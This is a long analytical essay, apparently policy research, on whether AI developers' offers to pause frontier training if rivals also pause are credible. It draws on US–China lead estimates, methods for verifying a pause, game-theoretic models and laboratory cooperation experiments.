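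Treating the actors' decisions as independent is a simplification, because companies and governments watch one another. One actor's compliance makes the others' more likely, and one defection may set off several more. This can raise the chance of full compliance well above 28%, but never above the chance that the least reliable actor complies. If Amodei is right that China is very unlikely to join a global pause, his condition is at least as unlikely to be met, even if everyone else is willing.

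It also matters whether the condition allows for a defector. If twelve actors each have a 90% chance of complying, the chance that at least eleven comply is 66%, more than double the chance that all twelve do. Whether one defector would be tolerable depends on who it is. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. A company two years behind would matter much less, at least at first. An offer that requires every rival to stop is unlikely ever to take effect. A leader who wanted it to could name the rivals that matter and say how much cheating by the rest would be tolerable, but none has done so.

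### The lead over China as a limit

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) also summarises Amodei's view that, unless China slows too, democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears that the projects would then run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to avoid, or would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

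Amodei had this idea before his call for pacing. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. His solution, which he admitted might be futile, was to use export controls on chips to widen the American lead and then spend part of it on safety. With a two-year lead, for example, developers might spend six months on safety. By January 2026 he sounded more pessimistic. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he then considered slowing or stopping fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. His September position allows some slowing, up to the size of the lead.

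A simple model of what the limit permits assumes that Chinese developers keep advancing at a steady rate, and that American developers would have advanced at the same rate had they not slowed down. If *L* is the American lead in months and *r* is the speed of the slowed American developers as a fraction of China's, the lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month and is gone after *L* / (1 − *r*) months.

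| Lead at the start | Gone after, if American developers stop | Gone after, at half speed | Gone after, at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Developers can make a lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping, but the total delay still equals the lead. With a six-month lead, they could stop completely for six months or run at half speed for a year, and either way they would end up six months behind where they would have been.

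Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two from pacing, but a lead of six to nine months would give the democracies at most that much time, and only if they gave up all of it. If they gave up a quarter of it, the share in his 2025 example, they would gain about two months. To gain a year or more, they need China to slow down as well, by agreement or because somebody holds it back.

A small Chinese slowdown would help a lot. If American developers go at half speed and Chinese ones at three-quarters speed, a six-month American lead lasts 24 months, long enough for the slowdown to delay the frontier by a year. The blog post *America First* suggests this might happen without any agreement, because slower American releases would slow China too if Chinese developers rely heavily on what American companies have already released. The post calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each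 foreign release derives from American models.

### How large the lead is

Most recent estimates of the lead in models range from a few months to nine months. Hassabis estimated about half a year in January, and Wang estimated six to nine months in November. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the lead in research and development at a few months but argues that this lead is the wrong thing to measure.

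Parrack sees the real American advantage as computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one, or roughly seven to one according to Wang. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so more chips mean more automated researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller because research doesn't divide neatly among more workers. So even if the United States used up its whole lead in models, it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips and have far more chips left than China to run AI in the economy and the military.

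If Parrack is right, Amodei's limit is too strict, because reaching parity would not mean losing. But the argument depends on America keeping its advantage in chips, and Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed or if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. Theft is a more immediate threat, because China could erase much or all of the lead overnight if it can copy American models or steal their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Parrack counts this as a reason for pacing, since pacing would give companies time to improve their security.

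By Anthropic's own account, a very large advantage in chips has so far produced only a modest lead in models. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, the company claims that democracies have a "substantial lead" in compute. It cites an analysis, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, which projects that the chipmaker Huawei will reach 4% of Nvidia's total compute capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese developers remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, rented computing power in foreign data centres, and distillation through thousands of fake accounts. This explanation leaves out the engineering that Chinese companies do themselves, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls on its competitors.

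Bauschard doubts that a single number can describe the lead. A country might be ahead in frontier models and behind in robotics, manufacturing or energy, and a better benchmark score does not give it more drones. He wants anyone who talks about the lead to say which capability they mean, how long the advantage would last and what one side could do to the other with it. He also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A larger lead could therefore leave the United States more room to slow down but also give China more reason to act before the United States had used it.

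The lead in models is the better guide to how long American developers could slow down before Chinese developers caught up, while the lead in compute is more relevant to how much catching up would matter.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Any pause that includes China needs both the US and Chinese governments, and neither has offered one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

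Bessent gave the same kind of reason for not pausing as the companies did, namely that a rival would carry on. That leaves open what Washington would do if China were willing to pause, but Bessent did not say that Washington would pause too, and President Trump has shown no interest in doing so. According to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), which carries an explainer by the news agency AFP, Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as "negative forces". Several Republicans worried that regulation could stifle innovation and let China win.

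Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

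China's foreign ministry was just as dismissive in public, describing Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". In the Carnegie discussion, Scott Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He thinks the position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, at least in public statements. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. Xi Jinping said during his state visit to Washington a year later that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). A government with this view can still reject a pause if it prefers to control its own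 developers and let them continue.

The two governments agreed at that summit, which ended on 25 September, to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, likewise mentions no limits on development.

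Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel may be valuable in a crisis, but it could not show that either side had stopped training, because each government chooses what to report. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by 11 November Bessent was saying the dialogue had been launched. Bessent had worked on the channel at talks before the summit, less than two weeks after ruling out a pause.

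### Open-weight models and newcomers

Even if both governments and every current frontier developer agreed to stop, people outside the agreement could keep improving open-weight models already released, using far less compute than it took to build them. Anyone can download the weights of these models, then retrain them or strip out their safeguards. The developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, so a pause in training would leave it in circulation. AFP notes that China encourages open-weight models, while the big American companies mostly prefer to keep their models closed.

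The longer a pause lasts, the more companies would have to join it. If the leaders stop, the frontier stays where it is while other companies move towards it. A company nine months behind when the pause began could reach the frontier nine months later if it kept up its pace. It would then be "at or near the frontier", so under Anthropic's condition it too would have to stop. Each additional company makes it less likely that all of them comply.

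The leading companies could slow newcomers by restricting access to their existing models, which would make distillation harder but lose them revenue. Only governments can bind a company that has made no promise, either by passing laws on who may train large models or by controlling chips.

### What a verifier would have to detect

Anthropic and Amodei both require a pause to be verifiable, so the parties would first have to agree on what to check. Leicht says the industry has no shared standard even for "paced" development. The term could refer to capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones.

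A pause looks simpler because it forbids one thing, training more capable models. But a developer or government that wanted to cheat could still:

- train a new model on chips that it claims are serving customers;
- train it on chips that it has hidden or rented abroad;
- improve its methods in small experiments, so as to jump ahead when the pause ends;
- use a powerful unreleased model to do its research in the meantime.

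Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more hopeful. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identifies six largely independent approaches that could back one another up. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

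Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a verifier can compare the number of chips factories have shipped with the number data centres declare. This gives an upper limit on how much computing power a country could have, provided the verifier can also count the chips the country makes itself.

Even a very accurate count of chips can miss enough of them for a large training run. If a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them, 20,000 are missing. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models on a little over 16,000, though that model is now far behind the frontier. A count also doesn't show what the declared chips are being used for.

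Satellites can spot a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it is doing. Neither shows whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. In conventional training, thousands of chips exchange updates constantly, while serving customers mostly takes smaller groups of chips. A device inside the data centre that records or limits traffic between groups could therefore expose a big training run or make it impractical.

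Newer training methods make it harder to tell training from serving customers. A developer can have a model produce enormous numbers of trial answers and then train it on the ones that score well. Most of that work is generating answers, which looks much like serving customers.

Developers could also keep logs of what their chips do, and a verifier could rerun random samples on trusted hardware to see whether the results match. If 1% of the log entries are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This works well for catching lies about declared chips, but it can't find undeclared ones.

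*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) stresses that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can match serial numbers, examine the wiring and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring devices. But they can do this only at sites they know about, and a developer might change things between visits.

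Inspections also conflict with security. The access that lets a foreign inspector confirm a pause might also help a spy steal model weights, and Parrack thinks such theft could wipe out the American lead. One commenter on *Contain and verify*, a forum post about AI competition between the United States and China, suggested that enough spying on both sides might instead create an uneasy balance and some transparency. Governments do use intelligence to check on treaties, but a government that relied on it to verify a pause would have to accept losing some of its own secrets.

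Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Evaluators with the access Leicht describes, to a company's internal models, logs, processes and communications, could notice things that counting chips would not reveal, such as a team refining a new training method in small experiments or an unreleased model doing most of a company's research. They could also ask staff what a training run is for.

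However, evaluators see only the company that admits them, so an evaluator at Anthropic would learn nothing about a secret project at a rival or in a government laboratory. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also narrow their access or ask them to leave, unless a law or contract prevents it. An international pause would need evaluators whom both the US and Chinese governments trusted inside their most valuable companies. Leicht suggests that government agencies, or companies investigating one another, could do some of the work, but that is easier to imagine within one country than between the two.

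### Growing efficiency

Compute-based checks also become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, reaching the same performance would take one-eighth as much compute after two years. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would by then permit models that had needed eight times the limit when the parties signed the agreement.

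Methods might improve at a quite different rate during a pause. Progress would probably slow if governments restricted experiments as well as large training runs, but it could speed up if AI systems kept doing research in secret. With a halving time of four months, for example, the two-year gain would be 64-fold instead of eightfold.

Chinese companies have had particular reason to become good at this. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how a shortage of chips and capital pushed them towards algorithmic and engineering solutions. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which needs less compute to run because it activates only part of the model for each fragment of text. Export controls may therefore have given Chinese developers practice in the skills that would make a limit on compute harder to enforce.

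The parties could lower the permitted size of a training run every few months to keep up with more efficient training methods. But the limit would eventually apply to small companies and university laboratories, and a verifier would have many more sites to watch.

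## When an offer to stop if others stop can be believed

Inspectors could tell a company whether its rivals had stopped, but the company might still not want to stop, because it could gain a lead while no one else was competing. The more a company would gain by continuing alone, the less believable its offer to stop is.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each stop or race. In each cell below, the first number is how much A values the outcome, and the second is how much B values it.

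| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Assurance game | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The tables differ only in what a company gets from racing while its rival stops. In the prisoner's dilemma this is worth 5, so A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by stopping. In the assurance game, racing alone is worth only 3. A still races if B races, but if B stops, A would rather stop too. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone.

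A company that sincerely offers to stop if its rivals stop is claiming to be in the assurance game, not the prisoner's dilemma. Many other remarks about the race fit both games, because in both everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, and a company does worst by stopping alone. Axios gave these two reasons for seeing a prisoner's dilemma among the companies, but they fit the assurance game equally well. It didn't mention what a company would do if its rivals had already slowed down, which is where the two games differ.

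Hassabis told Chang that he would advocate a general pause. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say the same if someone would enforce the pause on everyone, because the leader would then get 4 instead of 2. Anthropic's June forecast went further because it concerned the company's own conduct.

### How much trust stopping takes

Even in the assurance game, a company needs some confidence in its rival before it stops. If B stops with probability *p*, then A can expect:

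- 4*p* from stopping, because it gets 4 if B stops and 0 if B races;
- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing.

Stopping is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival stops, so *p* must be at least two thirds. A leader who made the offer sincerely would therefore still race if the rival seemed only 60% likely to stop, so continued racing does not prove that the offer was a lie.

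If four rivals must all stop and each decides independently, *p*⁴ has to reach two thirds, so each rival must be about 90% likely to stop. With eleven rivals, each must be about 96% likely to stop.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival stops, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and stopping is worth 4*p*. Racing is worth more for every possible value of *p*. Even a company certain that its rival had stopped would get 5 by racing and 4 by stopping, so no amount of trust makes stopping the better choice.

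More generally, let *a* be the payoff if both stop, *b* the payoff for racing alone, *c* the payoff if both race and *d* the payoff for stopping alone. As long as *a* is greater than *b*, the trust required is

(*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

If racing alone is worth 3.5 instead of 3, the company needs to be 80% sure that its rival will stop, and if racing alone is worth 4, it needs to be certain.

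In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could push AI companies to invest too little in safety. Without building a formal model, they identified factors similar to those in the calculation above. Companies are more likely to cooperate, they argued, when they trust one another (*p*), value joint success highly (*a*), lose little by cooperating alone (*d*), gain little by exploiting a rival's cooperation (*b*), and have a lot to lose if nobody cooperates (*c*). In the example, raising *a* or *d* by one point, or lowering *b* or *c* by one, cuts the trust required from two thirds to a half. A leader who wants rivals to take up a conditional offer can therefore try to change these payoffs. For instance, promising to compensate whoever stops first would raise *d*.

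### Which game the companies are in

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post whose author teaches philosophy, derives the answer from how dangerous superintelligence is. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with the AI under control, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control of it, and *q* the probability of losing control. If nobody builds, nothing happens, and the payoff is zero. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is less than zero, so that stopping together is better, when

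*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the risk has to exceed 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. Leaders often say they are racing because they fear that a rival will win and dominate everyone else. That fear can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make stopping alone worse, so a company needs more trust that its rivals will stop too before it stops.

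According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. If they also think catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should want to stop when their rivals do. One commenter objected that a leader might personally value winning far too much for this to hold, because superintelligence that arrives soon could save him from dying of old age.

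The post assumes the same risk for every builder, but the builder-first argument depends on the risks being different, which is a bigger difficulty for the conditional offer. Suppose a leader believes that the chance of losing control is 2% at his own company and 20% at a rival's, and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If *W* is the value of winning, racing alone is worth 0.98*W* − 0.18*W*, or 0.8*W*, to his company and −*W* to the rival. The leader would like the rival to stop but has no reason to stop in return. If everyone else stopped, he could also spend more time on safety, which would make continuing even more attractive. His offer to stop if less careful companies do is therefore harder to believe the more firmly he believes that his own company is unusually careful.

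Other writers have argued that countries face an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. They argue that under these assumptions a race would increase the risks of great-power war, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy, so the two sides face a "trust dilemma". A report from the research organisation RAND takes the opposite view in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

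In another game, which game theorists call Deadlock, the parties would rather race together than stop together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which two players who develop unsafely get 2 points each per round, and two who develop safely get 1 each. Unsafe players also risk a disaster in which they lose everything. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected total once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, although the unsafe choice still earns more points in every round.

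Zuckerberg objects to tight controls as such, so he sounds more like a player in Deadlock than in either of the other games. Leaders who disagree about the risk may well be playing different games in the same race. If so, one leader's sincere offer to stop will not persuade the others to stop too.

### Aumann's objection

A leader in the assurance game has good reason to announce that he would stop if others did, even if he means to race. In the assurance table, a company that races gets 3 if its rival stops and only 2 if its rival races too, so it gains by persuading the rival to stop. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do", because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever they intend to do themselves (quoted in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

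Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that binds no one. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, apply two tests to such statements about the speaker's plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will stop if you do" fails both tests in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game it is self-committing, because a company that expects its rival to stop wants to stop as well, but it isn't self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave.

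Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but doubt his conclusion. They suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to get the two hunters to hunt stag. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of what somebody says, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that it matters whether the speaker talks before or after deciding. Someone who has already decided to hunt rabbits will say "stag" anyway, but someone who speaks before deciding may expect to be believed, and will then want to hunt stag.

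One of Farrell and Rabin's examples closely resembles the AI companies' offers. Two firms dominate a market, and one proposes that both cut their output until one of them cheats, after which both go back to producing as much as suits them. If the firms care enough about future profits, each would want to keep the bargain. But a firm that meant to cheat would make the proposal too, since it would profit while the other held back. The proposal would pass both tests if the punishment for cheating left the cheater sufficiently worse off than if nobody had proposed a bargain. Farrell and Rabin add that antitrust law is against such invitations, on the suspicion that they work, and that experiments generally support that suspicion.

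AI companies face the further problem that, unlike Aumann's players, they can't be sure of each other's payoffs. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, can be sure how much Anthropic would value racing alone. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this difficulty with a job applicant, Sally, who tells an employer that she is very able. The employer can believe her if a less able Sally would hate the demanding job, but has no reason to if she would want it anyway for the pay. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma is like the less able Sally who wants the pay, because he gains if his rivals think he is in an assurance game.

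### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these arguments on volunteers playing for small sums. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a game in which the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. Two players who both made the risky, cooperative choice got 1,000 each, but a player who cooperated alone got nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, according to Charness's account, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one of them could announce a plan, and 90% when both could. Aumann's objection does not apply to this game, though, because a player who takes the safe 800 gains nothing by misleading the partner.

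Clark, Kay and Sefton compared this game with one that does reward misleading the partner in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (working paper 1997, journal article 2001). In the second game, the safe choice paid 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester to play ten rounds, each with a different partner. In half the sessions, both partners announced their plans by computer before choosing.

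People announced cooperation about equally often in both versions of the game, but they kept their word far less often when they could gain by misleading their partner. When both partners had announced that they would cooperate, both did so in 137 of 148 cases (93%) in the original game and in 32 of 130 (25%) in the alternative. In the alternative game, messages persuaded more people to cooperate, but they also raised the share of rounds in which only one partner cooperated from 27% to 47%, leaving many cooperators with nothing.

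Charness got a much more encouraging result in Barcelona. His 252 participants, mostly students, played ten rounds each, and in most sessions one member of each pair sent the other a written note of their intended move. In all three assurance games he used, players could gain by misleading their partner, and one game required the same two-thirds trust as the example above. Across the three games, both players cooperated in 86% of rounds with notes and 16% without.

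He then made senders choose their move before writing the note, and joint cooperation fell to 38%. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, and in two others cooperation quickly collapsed. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds and kept the promise in seven.

| Experiment | Messages | Both cooperated without messages | Both cooperated with messages |
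|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, no reward for misleading | From one player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues, no reward for misleading | From both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, no reward for misleading | From both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, misleading pays | From both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, misleading pays | From one player, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
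| Charness, misleading pays | From one player, after choosing | 13% | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | From one player, before choosing | Not tested | 2% |

Nobody has fully explained the gap between Manchester and Barcelona. Charness used the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure and got 84% joint cooperation, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the gap. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust a handwritten note more than a computer message, or that the two groups of students may have had different expectations of their fellow players.

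The Barcelona results suggest that Aumann was too pessimistic about assurance games, but the prisoner's dilemma result is a reason not to take offers at face value. Most people promised to cooperate, and almost none did when breaking the promise paid better. The order of events also matters for AI companies. A company that orders its chips and plans its next training runs before offering to stop is in much the same position as a sender who chose a move before sending the message.

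Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which players had every reason to be truthful. Players kept most of their agreements to cooperate, but they proposed cooperating only about half the time and mostly settled for the safe outcome. The safe outcome gave each player 900 points and cooperating gave each 1,000, so the gain probably seemed too small to justify the risk. A company that is benefiting from the race may likewise see little reason to propose a stop, even if it would keep its word.

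The players were mostly students, playing for about ten dollars or a few pounds with partners they could not identify. Company leaders have reputations to protect, which should make them more careful about breaking promises. But a general stop requires several of them to cooperate at once, and they have far more to gain by cheating than the students did.

### What makes an offer informative

How much an offer should change a rival's mind depends on how many insincere leaders would also make it. Suppose that a rival starts out thinking it equally likely that a leader is sincere or insincere, and that sincere leaders always make the offer:

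- If all insincere leaders make it too, the rival should still think the leader 50% likely to be sincere.
- If half of them make it, the figure rises to 67%, just enough for the two-company example.
- If one in nine makes it, the figure reaches 90%, about enough for the example with four rivals.

An offer is informative when insincere leaders have a reason not to make it. One possible reason is that the offer comes with a burden, but the burden must be heavier for insincere leaders than for sincere ones. Economists call this costly signalling, after Michael Spence's idea that able workers acquire qualifications that less able workers would find too difficult to be worth getting. Money spent on safety research is a weak signal, because a company can benefit from the research whether or not it means to stop. Letting in an outside evaluator is a stronger signal, because it is a small burden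 for a company that will keep its word and a large one for a company that plans to train a model in secret.

Checking also discourages false offers, because rivals who catch a company cheating can start racing again, and the cheat profits only until then.

An offer is also easier to believe if it is worded so that others can tell whether it has been kept. The players in Barcelona announced which of two moves they would make in a particular round, so their partners knew straight away whether they had kept their word. Anthropic's June offer names no rivals and depends on verification systems that do not exist yet, so nobody could show today that the company had broken it. An insincere company could have published the same words at no risk, so the words alone are weak evidence of sincerity. An offer that named the rivals, defined stopping and set a date would be riskier for an insincere company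 to make.

A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into the assurance game. Racing alone is worth 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, but if a company would lose 2 for racing after its rival had stopped, racing alone would be worth only 3. If inspectors would catch the company only half the time, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect. Because the promise is conditional, the company would face no penalty if its rival kept racing, so accepting the penalty would not commit it to stopping alone. A contract that took effect once enough rivals had signed could impose such a penalty.

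### Models of the race

Formal models try to derive the payoffs from assumptions about risk, profit and what companies know about one another. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous the more the teams know about one another's capabilities.

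Teams in this model cannot say "we will stop if you do", because each decides only once and can't respond to what the others do. Knowing that a rival is close behind therefore only gives a team a reason to cut corners. This makes the model limited evidence against the hope that openness will make conditional offers work.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh show that letting companies respond to one another changes the result. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress and decide when to stop for good. Each thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With low trust, the firms always race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

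They also find that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be self-sustaining even when the firms are sure of each other's rationality. This cannot happen under perfect transparency. A credible offer to stop would matter most when trust is intermediate, because it could determine which outcome the firms expect.

In September the same economists analysed pacing in a separate paper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. What they do depends on how large that risk is:

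- At low risk, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, and joint pacing cannot last.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.
- At high risk, racing by both stops being stable, because the firm in front gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

An offer to stop if all rivals stop makes most sense when the risk is intermediate. If the risk is low, a firm that cares only about profit would not honour the offer. If the risk is high, the front-runner should slow down at least a little even if no one else does. A leader who calls the danger extreme but will not slow at all until everyone else does therefore needs some other explanation for waiting.

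In one of their intermediate cases, two level firms that pace together earn about 16% more than two that race together. If a firm slightly in front slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then doesn't slow down, the firm ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. If real payoffs were like this, a front-runner would lose little by slowing down first to test its rivals' offers. But these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real payoffs.

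Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals can see an AI system only when its maker releases it, a firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate risk, joint pacing may then survive only if the delay between building and releasing a system is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the delay. Here, unlike in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, more information reduces the danger because firms can use it to reward restraint and punish cheating.

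Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and measure how bad a catastrophe would be against the value of a safe win. Their formulas give these results for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty:

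| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

The middle row is an assurance game. But in this model, a state that pauses can still win safely later, so the payoff for a joint pause includes the prospect of building superintelligence. A prohibition that might last for decades would be worth less to a state that wanted the technology soon.

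The results also change when one state is ahead. If the front-runner would win 73% of the time when both made the same choice, it prefers a joint pause once catastrophe is about 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard prefers one only once that figure reaches about 2.8. Between those values, only the front-runner could sincerely offer to stop if its rival did. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for the whole field to slow. In this model, that lead is a reason to believe Amodei, though it also sounds like a reason for suspicion, because a front-runner gains less by racing against a rival that has paused.

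Companies can also end up in a race that none of them wants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects to lose more than it gains from achieving AGI. A company can therefore act recklessly and still sincerely wish that everyone would stop. The paper finds that giving firms a way to commit themselves can help in some circumstances. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race between countries could create conditions for cooperation.

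### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a company or a country as a single person with settled preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a country contains many smaller contests, such as a governing party's effort to win the next election. Companies are divided too, as the disagreement among the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter showed. A chief executive who offers to stop may be describing his own preferences accurately, but the board might value racing alone at 5 while he values it at 3.

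A company's investors can have different interests from its leaders. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience makes pacing easier to sustain and impatience favours racing, at least where the risk grows as firms get further ahead of safety research. A company preparing to go public may become less patient if its new shareholders care mainly about the next few quarters. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Leaders who also care about the other people it would harm should be readier to slow down, but they may not be able to persuade their shareholders to give up profits for that reason.

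Several models also allow only two choices, so they cannot represent pacing. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option, in which a state keeps developing but gives safety more weight, would be rational in some very specific circumstances. They also assume that the race ends when somebody builds superintelligence, although the losers might keep developing and cause a catastrophe themselves.

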